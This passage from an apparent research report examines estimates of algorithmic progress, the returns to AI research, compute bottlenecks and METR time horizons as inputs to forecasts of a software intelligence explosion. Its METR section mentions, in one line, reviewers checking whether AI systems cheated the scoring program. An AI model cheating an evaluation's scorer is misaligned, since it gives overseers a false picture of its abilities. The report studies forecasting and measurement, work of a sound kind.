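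A more direct approach is to pick a narrow band of capability and track how much less compute later models needed to reach it. The median across ten bands was a tenfold reduction a year, but individual bands ranged from twofold to 400-fold. With so few models, two that happen to be released close together can dominate the estimate. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would annualise to a 244-million-fold improvement in algorithms.

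### Four estimates and what they cover

Modellers usually choose between these figures and two others. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the figure at 3.5-fold a year. They measured capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Ho reviewed the literature in an essay for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of tenfold a year.

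| Source | Growth of A per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) | Pre-training only |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | about 3.5 times | 2 to 40 (95%, as Ho's essay lists it) | Finished models, but mostly pre-training compute |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6 times | 1 to 50 (across families) | Finished models, but mostly pre-training compute |
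| Epoch AI, 2026 | about 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) | All of training, including post-training |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of development. The 2024 regression deliberately excludes post-training, which is the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The middle rows are harder to classify. Cunningham and colleagues list the 3.5 as an estimate for the whole development process, whereas Ho's essay lists it as mostly pre-training. Both are partly right, because the capability scores are for finished models and so include gains from post-training, but the compute figures come largely from pre-training, since companies publish little about the rest. If a developer spends more compute on post-training and nobody counts it, the resulting gain becomes part of the residual and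 is attributed to better algorithms.

The tenfold figure is a judgement that Ho admits might change from day to day. It has some support from outside the regressions. Early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute, though the switch to reasoning models can happen only once. Anthropic has also informally estimated post-training progress at threefold a year, which gives ninefold when multiplied by threefold for pre-training, but it published no reasoning for its estimate. The choice of figure still matters because modellers calculate r from it.

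### Errors in training-compute estimates

The residual also depends on g_T, and outsiders have to guess the training compute of most recent frontier models. Anthropic provided a rare check on these guesses in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from the company that this total includes post-training.

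An error by a constant factor does not affect the growth rate. If every estimate is three times too high, every value of ln T shifts by the same amount, so g_T and k do not change. Only the level of A is wrong, because at every date the algorithms are three times as efficient as analysts thought.

The estimated growth rate is wrong when the error in the compute estimates changes over time. If the estimates were accurate in 2024 and three times too high in 2026, they overstate annual compute growth by a factor of about 1.7. The residual is then too small by the same factor, so an estimate of sixfold a year should have been about tenfold. This can happen even if the error for Claude models has never changed. The first Claude model dates from 2023, so all earlier frontier models came from other developers, and the average error rises as Claude models make up more of the frontier.

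The bias can also reverse. Suppose the error grows with the size of the training run, so that estimated ln T rises 10 per cent faster than the true value. If the analyst estimates k from the same models, k comes out too low by the same proportion. Both terms in the residual formula then rise by 10 per cent, and so does g_A. The family method mostly avoids this problem because Meta published the sizes and training data of its LLaMA models.

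Under that method, a growing overestimate of Anthropic's compute would mean that algorithms have improved faster than the published figure indicates. Kaplan, writing from inside the company, likewise says that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of capability growth in recent years. The 2024 regression, which covers an earlier period, attributed 60 to 95 per cent of progress to compute.

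### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 22,000-fold gain is a residual, so it doesn't show which improvements produced it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain it by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most individual changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including generous estimates from the literature for changes they couldn't test, such as better data, the total gain was about 76-fold.

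They found much of the missing gain by varying the scale. The transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM, improves faster as compute grows. At one level of loss it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a lower (better) level it needed 29 times less. If the reducible part of the loss falls as T^(−p) for the old design and T^(−q) for the new one, with q larger than p, then the saving grows in proportion to

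T^(1 − p/q)

A single invention can therefore look like continuous progress. With an exponent of 0.35 and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the measured saving rises by more than 60 per cent every year even if nobody invents anything else.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the compute of 2023 and attribute a 352-fold efficiency gain to the transformer. They attribute another 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The benefits of the transformer and Chinchilla scaling both depend on scale, and together they account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

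On this account, the growth rate of A depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with one further improvement, mixture of experts, becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its growth rate relative to them is zero. Treating the 63 per cent as researchers' output in a takeoff model would mean fitting β to growth that researchers didn't produce.

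The exact factors are less certain than the mechanism. The largest LSTM experiments used under 10¹⁷ operations, but the conclusion is about runs of about 10²², so the curves extend five orders of magnitude beyond the data. LSTMs have also been tuned far less at scale than transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25 per cent either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But their reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and it stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

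### Better data

Some of the remainder may not come from algorithms in the ordinary sense. Ho's essay for Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho concludes, following an argument by Beren Millidge, that much of the gain probably comes from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text generated by other models, aimed at the tasks they care about. They spend billions of dollars on data.

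The clearest case is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Analysts normally count only the small model's compute, so a thirtyfold gain appears in the residual. That gain does not help developers build a more capable frontier model on a fixed stock of chips, because someone has to train the teacher first.

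The available estimates don't fully explain progress through better data either. When Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into their benchmark dataset, their estimate fell only from sixfold to fivefold, though they note that companies often don't disclose distillation and that synthetic data is now hard to exclude. For filtered web text, Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most historical datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Large gains from data would have to come mainly from synthetic text and post-training, for which there is the least public evidence.

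The kind of data responsible for progress matters for a takeoff model. If AI systems can build better training tasks for their successors, the resulting gains could contribute to the feedback loop without more training compute. If progress depends on buying expert work from people, a count of AI researchers omits part of the input, and an estimate of r based on that count is too high.

### Two formulas with one history

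Cunningham and colleagues give an example that shows what scale-dependence could do to a forecast. In place of a logarithmic scale, they use an index of capability that is simply proportional to effective compute:

C = A × T

They set against it an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Under the alternative formula, better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. As long as T exceeds A, the smaller of the two is A, so the formulas are identical. Researchers therefore can't distinguish them using a record of frontier models from that period, however long or accurate it is.

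Now suppose that developers stop adding compute when T is ten times A, and that A goes on tripling every year. Capability, relative to its level at the freeze, develops like this:

| Years after compute stops growing | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 10 |
| 5 | 243 | 10 |

The paths separate after 2.1 years, when A catches up with T. From then on, capability in the second model stays at T², whatever researchers discover. Automating research would not raise this ceiling, but if it made A grow ten times as fast, capability would reach the ceiling in two and a half months. The assumed starting ratio of ten has no basis in data, because the shared history doesn't show how far away the ceiling is.

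Small training runs distinguish the two formulas better than frontier runs do. Under the second formula, a run with T below A reaches T² with either old or new algorithms, so recent inventions should give no gain at small scale. In the experiments, the gain there was about eightfold, which rules out the formula in its literal form. The gain also grew with compute, which counts against the simple product. The correct formula is probably somewhere between the two, with capability growth on fixed compute slowing down but not stopping.

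Even that may be too pessimistic, for a reason Cunningham and colleagues raise. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. They had little incentive to look for algorithms that make the most of a small training run, as academic groups sometimes do. If compute stopped growing, developers might start looking for them, an effect economists call directed technical change. Past data can't show how well this would work, since the frontier companies have never had to try.

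### When compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues ask what a slowdown would do if algorithmic progress itself depends on compute, through experiments. They assume that time horizon, Y, is a function of effective compute, and that the discovery equation applies with experimental compute, E, as the only research input. In steady growth g_A equals (λ/β) g_E. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at the same rate g, then

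g_Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g

where γ is the elasticity of time horizon to effective compute. If γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizon.

They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. A common slope of about 0.45 explained 91 per cent of the variation in log time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark. This rose to 95 per cent after they corrected for models with too little training data for their size. Before the correction, the largest models fell slightly below the line. They acknowledge that two families are limited evidence.

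The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems would complete month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. The delay is seven years at 80 per cent reliability, because systems reach that standard later and more of the progress towards it comes after compute growth slows.

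If algorithms improve at a fixed rate regardless of compute, as is conventionally assumed, the same historical data imply a much smaller slowdown. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving 3.5-fold, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by only about 26 per cent. The cut is 50 per cent if algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate that it is still 45 per cent if human researchers also contribute to discovery.

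The model assumes that compute is the only research input, so adding automated researchers can't speed up progress, and the model can't produce a takeoff driven by software alone. The forecast is explicitly conditional on no such takeoff happening. It also relies on past growth having been steady, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

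Recent experience is some evidence against a strict dependence on training compute. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before the February essay without much growth in training compute, and some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ operations. But this is weak evidence about compute for experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues treat as the source of new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a company kept its final runs the same size for years while its experiments grew severalfold, an analyst who tracked only the final runs would record the resulting gains as algorithmic progress that needed no extra compute.

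## Estimating the returns to research from past inputs and outputs

Estimating the returns to research, r, requires historical data on algorithmic efficiency and on the research effort behind it. If growth was balanced, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Disagreements about efficiency therefore lead to disagreements about r, and the difficulty of measuring effort adds further uncertainty. Published central estimates for different kinds of software range from about 0.3 to 3.5. If AI research were fully automated, progress would slow at the low end of that range and accelerate sharply at the high end.

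### A Bayesian estimate from one growth rate

For most kinds of software, analysts know only roughly how much more efficient the best programs became over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues designed a method for such cases, which starts from an exact solution of the discovery equation. If algorithmic efficiency is A₁ at the first date and A₂ at the second, then

A₂^β − A₁^β = βθ ∫ R^λ dt

where θ is the productivity constant and the integral adds up R^λ over the time between the two dates. One pair of observations gives one equation, but λ, β and θ are all unknown. An analyst would need the value of A on at least four dates to solve for all three, and on more dates if progress is partly random.

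The next step is to add the randomness explicitly:

dA/A = θ A^(−β) R^λ dt + s A^(−β/2) R^(λ/2) dW

The first term is the ordinary discovery equation. In the second, W is a random walk and s sets how much luck matters. The exponents in the second term are half those in the first, so more research effort has the same effect as more time. A year in which R^λ is twice as high counts as two ordinary years, with twice the expected progress and about 1.4 times the random spread. This form also has a known, exact probability distribution for A at any later date, so an analyst can choose values for the four parameters, put in the record of research effort, and calculate how probable the observed gain was.

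That probability is the likelihood. A computer combines it with the broad prior described earlier and draws a large sample of parameter sets from the posterior distribution. Dividing λ by β in each set gives a distribution for r.

Erdil and colleagues applied the method to four fields. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in computer vision, every 11 months in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), every 2 years in SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once), and every 6.3 years in linear programming, a standard type of optimisation. They measured effort by counting the different authors publishing on each subject, using data from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers.

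The resulting medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are 1.44 and 1.58, and more than three quarters of each distribution lies above 1. Simply dividing the growth rates gives 1.45 and 1.66, so in these two fields the Bayesian calculation mainly adds an interval. In linear programming it also lowers the estimate from 1.51 to 1.08, probably because the prior for r has a median of 1 and a single observation cannot outweigh it.

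SAT solvers have by far the highest median, 3.54. The two growth rates used to calculate it imply that the number of authors grew by only about 8 per cent a year, so even moderate progress looks like a high return. The figure for progress is rough. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a finding from the abstract of a paper on the history of SAT solvers, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 6.9 treats that doubling time as exact.

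The intervals also assume that the discovery equation holds, which can't be tested with one observation. With longer data series, Erdil and colleagues could at least test whether research effort had a detectable effect. They could not reject the hypothesis of no effect for American productivity (p = 0.13), but they could for the chess engine Stockfish (p = 0.004), where they estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The central estimate for the software field with the best data is therefore below 1, but only by about one standard error.

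### Papers as a measure of effort

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the input. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. Tadepalli lists Ho and Whitfill's medians for computer vision and language models, and Chan and colleagues put all three central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

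| Field | Erdil and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | between 1.2 and 1.9 (0.38 to 2.71) |
| Language models | – | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | – |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | – |

Ho and Whitfill's interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models. They don't put much weight on this result, because they hope only that the ratio of λ to β is reliable, and they consider the values of λ above 1 in earlier estimates unrealistic.

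The ratio is sensitive too, as the first row shows. The median drops by about an eighth, from 1.44 to 1.26, even though both studies select computer vision papers with the same catalogue codes. A small change in the data seems to be the cause, probably either a different count (Ho and Whitfill describe their input as papers, Chan and colleagues as unique authors) or a later copy of the catalogue.

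### A calculation from OpenAI's growth rates

A count of papers misses people who train models at companies and publish nothing. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, the growth of effort is a weighted average of the growth of compute (1.3 a year) and of staff (0.85). With their weight of 0.67 on compute, effort grows at

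g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

which is a little more than a tripling each year. Algorithmic efficiency grows at 1.1, so

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

This is about half the 1.89 estimated for language models from paper counts, mainly because the two estimates measure effort differently. With efficiency growing at 1.1, an r of 1.89 implies that effort grew only about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 3.2-fold at OpenAI. Automated research would accelerate if r were 1.89, but the lower estimate is just short of the level needed for acceleration.

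The value of 0.96 applies when compute and staff grow together. If compute stays fixed, only the staff part of the weighted average can grow, and the figure falls to

(1 − 0.67) × 0.96 = 0.32

The weight on compute comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, making compute 59 per cent of the total. Ho and Whitfill raise this to about 75 per cent when they count only research staff, include pay in shares and use a broader definition of research spending, and they take the average of the two figures. The choice hardly affects r, which is 0.99 at the lower share and 0.93 at the higher one, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. The figure for researchers alone falls much more, from 0.40 to 0.23.

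Algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow about 33-fold a year for the researcher-only figure to reach 1 with the central weight, or 15-fold with the lowest. Ho and Whitfill point out that the same cut, to a third, also brings all their paper-based medians below 1. The median for language models falls to 0.63, although the top of the interval is still 1.07.

### The effect of the output measure

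The 1.1 in this calculation corresponds to threefold growth a year, the lowest of the estimates in the previous section. Other estimates give quite different values of r. If effort and efficiency each grow by a constant factor every year, r is the logarithm of the growth factor for efficiency divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for effort:

| Growth of efficiency per year | r if effort grows 2.3-fold (OpenAI's staff alone) | r if effort triples | r if effort grows 3.7-fold (OpenAI's compute alone) |
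|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Even this table understates the uncertainty. The full range of the benchmark-based estimate runs from no improvement to fiftyfold growth. If effort triples, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, r could be anywhere from 0 to 3.6.

The tenfold figure, though, includes gains from post-training, so the measure of effort has to include the people and compute that produced those gains. Companies have probably expanded that work faster than the rest of their research since reasoning models appeared. If so, total effort also grew faster, and r rises by less than reading down a column of the table suggests.

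Tadepalli has measured how much this one input matters to a forecast. The model behind the calculation departs from the standard equation, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and lets AI contribute in two ways. Efficiency is how much work AI systems do per unit of compute on tasks they can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks they can perform at all. Each has its own returns:

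r_E = λη / β and r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here η is the percentage gain in efficiency from a one per cent rise in the level of AI technology, μ is the percentage by which the same rise shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ measures substitution between tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both r_E and r_C exceed 1. If efficiency improves alone, AI systems do the same tasks with less compute, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If capability improves alone, a fixed stock of compute is spread over more and more tasks.

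Tadepalli estimates r_E at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and r_C at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulated draws. That share is zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so even a precise estimate of r_E above 1 would not show whether experiments limit research progress.

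### From estimates of r to forecasts

Some forecasters adjust the historical figure for the ways in which a takeoff would differ from the past. An early example is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, in their later simulation for Forethought, set out the adjustments one at a time. They begin with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which they consider the best data available, and reach a median of 1.2:

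| Step | Change | Value of r |
|---|---|---|
| Historical estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI systems more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | about 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | about 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | × 0.7 | 1.2 |

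The first adjustment accounts for a difference between training and running AI systems. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model with the same chips, and Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings of the research workforce that improvement is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The 9/16 is the ratio of two estimated doubling times for efficiency on the same image-recognition task. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months. OpenAI found 16 months when it held performance fixed, which excludes gains that appear only as systems get larger. The last step assumes that software can improve by about ten more orders of magnitude, that r falls steadily to zero over that range, and that three of the ten will have been achieved by 2030.

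The final value is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The median would be 0.6 without the doubling in the first step, and 2.1 without the correction for hardware scale.

The step for experimental compute is the most contentious. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter when compute stops growing, whereas Ho and Whitfill's weights reduce it by two thirds. Using the larger cut in the table would lower the median from 1.2 to about 0.5. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Because those runs have grown along with total compute, the number of such experiments that companies could run has not increased, so past progress cannot have depended on having more of them. They also think experiments limit post-training less. This is a serious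 argument, but it implies that large experiments are essential, which would matter a great deal if automation multiplied the number of researchers by a hundred.

Davidson and Houlden spread probability evenly on a log scale from 0.4 to 3.6, or from a third of the median to three times the median. About 58 per cent of the distribution lies above 1, which gives their roughly 60 per cent probability that progress accelerates after full automation. Because they chose the median and width, this probability is a considered judgement rather than the result of a statistical fit.

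Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates without adjustment. The averages of these estimates imply an r of about 1.4 and are the values in the earlier worked example, in which progress becomes ten times faster after about 18 months. If λ stays at 1.40 and only β changes, this acceleration takes 27 months with an r of 1.2 and 11 months with an r of 1.9. With OpenAI's r of 0.96, progress never becomes ten times faster. If r is 0.96 and compute stays fixed with a weight of 0.67, each doubling of efficiency takes about twice as long as the one before.

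The projection also starts from a different growth rate than Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI. Its first doubling takes 4.5 months, or about sixfold growth a year, while the calculation uses threefold. Starting from threefold growth would lengthen the projected year and a half to nearly two and a half years. Using sixfold growth in both would keep the faster start and also raise r for language models, so a consistent projection could be slower or faster than the published one.

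Two forecasts can both have r above 1 and still predict very different rates of acceleration. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, λ times the weight on researchers is 0.3 and β is 0.25. Because the difference is only 0.05, each doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the last, compared with 76 per cent for Chan and colleagues. Starting from the same 4.5-month doubling time, Davidson and Houlden's feedback loop alone would take about ten years to make progress ten times faster. By then efficiency would have risen by 20 orders of magnitude, beyond the ceiling of 6 to 16 that they assume. Most of the acceleration in their median case comes at the moment of automation, when AI systems multiply the research workforce 900-fold and software progress immediately becomes about eight times faster.

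All these figures apply to fully automated research. For today's partly automated research, Cunningham and colleagues use a different threshold, a 15 per cent gain in research productivity for each unit of capability.

### Substitution between compute and researchers

The cut from 0.96 to 0.32 depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, which fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. To let σ take other values, economists use the constant-elasticity production function:

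R = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

In the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, K is compute for experiments, L is researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the same for any mix of inputs. As σ approaches 1, the function approaches the Cobb-Douglas form.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each range of σ implies if AI systems can do everything a researcher does and the stock of compute is fixed:

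- If σ is above 1, researchers can eventually stand in for compute, and progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, the usual condition that r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates when (1−γ)λ exceeds β.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier.

They consider the last condition implausible because it would allow a constant number of human researchers to produce an explosion without help from AI.

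To estimate σ, they looked at how AI companies responded to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. In the constant-elasticity function, a one per cent rise in relative wages increases compute per researcher by σ per cent:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

Here w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of compute, so σ is the slope of a straight line. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line, with a separate constant for each company, to panel data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The panel has 27 company-year observations, mostly from DeepMind and OpenAI. Headcounts came from a business database, and wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute was the rental cost of the chips each company was probably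 using.

The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so on this evidence compute and researchers are strong substitutes. The picture reversed when Whitfill and Wu changed the definition of the compute input. In their second version, what matters is how many experiments near the scale of the largest models a company can run:

E = x K / T

T is the compute for training frontier models, and x describes how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, x is 1,000. Replacing K with E in the production function adds ln T to the regression. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value when inputs work only in fixed proportions.

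The two versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, which is how buyers behave when one input can replace another. They also spent a growing share on experiments despite the rising price, as buyers do when they cannot manage without an input.

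It is hard to tell from the data which of these readings is right, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate mentioned at the end of the previous section implies a very different share for OpenAI that year, with final training runs using only a tenth of research compute. If the true share were different but constant, the constant term of the first regression would absorb the error, but a share that changed over time would bias the slope.

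The second regression has a deeper problem. If K is always a third of T, then E changes only when x does, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. Controlling for T also removes all the variation in K, and the estimate of σ then depends entirely on how headcounts moved with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". They also suggest testing the first version by adding training compute, which should not change the slope if that version is correct. This test is weak here because they calculated research compute from training compute.

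### How low the ceiling would be

If σ is below 1, the next thing a forecaster needs to know is the height of the ceiling. Suppose that K and L both equal 1 today and that the number of researchers then grows without limit. Research effort rises at most to

γ^(σ/(σ−1))

times its present level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with σ at about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. The formula gives 32 for that σ if the two inputs have equal weight. A thirtyfold speed-up would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense, but while it lasted it would compress a decade of software progress into four months.

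The height of the ceiling depends heavily on which input is scarcer now. With σ still at 0.83, a weight of two thirds on compute, as in Ho and Whitfill's budget figures, lowers the ceiling to about 8, while a weight of one third raises it to 243. Compute has grown faster than staff at AI companies, so researchers may have become the scarcer input, but the companies' heavy spending on compute suggests the opposite. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is only 1.5, 2 or 3 for compute weights of two thirds, one half and one third respectively.

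Epoch AI argued that compute would stop a software-driven acceleration if the two inputs are complements (σ below 1). It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research and cited evidence from other parts of the economy. Davidson replied that economy-wide estimates may understate how far researchers could replace compute in the long run. A company can do little about a shortage of machines in its existing production process, but given time it can redesign the process to use fewer of them. Chan and colleagues list several ways to reduce the need for compute in AI research, including better extrapolation from small experiments, more efficient experiments, methods that rely less on compute, and algorithms that researchers can improve without running experiments. Better extrapolation would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where they assume x is constant.

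The reply is plausible, but it is hard to check against data from a period when companies could simply buy more compute. It also depends on how quickly the redesign happens. If automated researchers found ways to use less compute within months, as they might, the long-run substitution figure would be the right one for modelling a takeoff. If they first had to run large experiments to learn which small ones to trust, the short-run figure would be more accurate.

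### Which way the errors run

Better measurement could move the estimates of r in either direction. The OpenAI estimate is probably too low because it leaves out academic research. OpenAI draws on ideas from universities, where Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have grown more slowly than at AI companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. For example, if a third of the useful effort came from academia and grew at 0.5 a year, r would rise from 0.96 to 1.18. The correction would be smaller if methods from outside the companies often fail at frontier scale, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge they might.

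Using paper counts to measure research input can bias the estimate of r in either direction. A narrow definition of the field leaves out relevant work from neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision that lets signals skip layers of a network. The estimate of r is too low if the omitted fields grew more slowly than the counted one, and too high if they grew faster. It is also too high if companies have become more secretive, because the number of papers would then grow more slowly than the amount of research.

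Rapid growth in compute makes the estimates too high for a takeoff on fixed hardware, because some of the measured gains appear only at large scale. Davidson and Houlden correct for this with the factor of 9/16, which comes from image recognition. The correction might need to be larger for language models, given how much of the historical gain Gundlach and colleagues traced to scale-dependent improvements. Counting only people also makes the estimates too high, because it credits researchers with progress that came from more compute for experiments. With OpenAI's numbers, counting only staff gives the 1.29 mentioned earlier, four times the 0.32 that Ho and Whitfill's weights give for growth in staff alone.

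Leaving out post-training makes the estimates too low. The 1.1 in the OpenAI calculation covers only pre-training, but the staff and compute figures also cover post-training, so the calculation counts the inputs to post-training without its results. Replacing 1.1 with the rate for tenfold growth, which includes post-training, raises r from 0.96 to 2.0. The figure for growth in researchers alone rises from 0.32 to 0.66, which is still below the threshold.

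## Fitting curves to capability trends

Estimates of r depend on a record of research effort, the input outsiders know least about. Many people who forecast automated research don't use this record. They plot a measure of capability against the release dates of AI systems, fit a curve, and extend it to the level at which they think AI could take over the research. The usual measure is time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

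### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. Skilled professionals are timed as they attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and people review suspicious runs to check whether the system cheated the scoring program.

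The next step is to fit a logistic curve for each system, on the assumption that its odds of success fall by a constant factor whenever human time doubles:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = u − v log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. The values of u and v differ between systems. At the 50 per cent horizon, H, the left-hand side is zero, so

log₂ H = u / v

A system with u = 4 and v = 0.5 succeeds on 98 per cent of one-minute tasks and has a horizon of 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours. If v were 0.25, it would succeed on the same share of one-minute tasks, but its horizon would be 2¹⁶ minutes, or about 1,100 hours. The horizon H can therefore become much longer if success depends less on task length, and it is infinite if v falls to zero.

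A system with a four-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different four-hour tasks, and the four hours do not measure how long the system works. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

It is doubtful that multiplying task length by a constant factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. On this curve, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises roughly in line with log time elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both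 are tenfold increases. The frontier crossed the flat region somewhere between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o3, with about 110 minutes in 2025, so the flat region explains some of the growth in that period but not the growth since.

### The trend and its error bars

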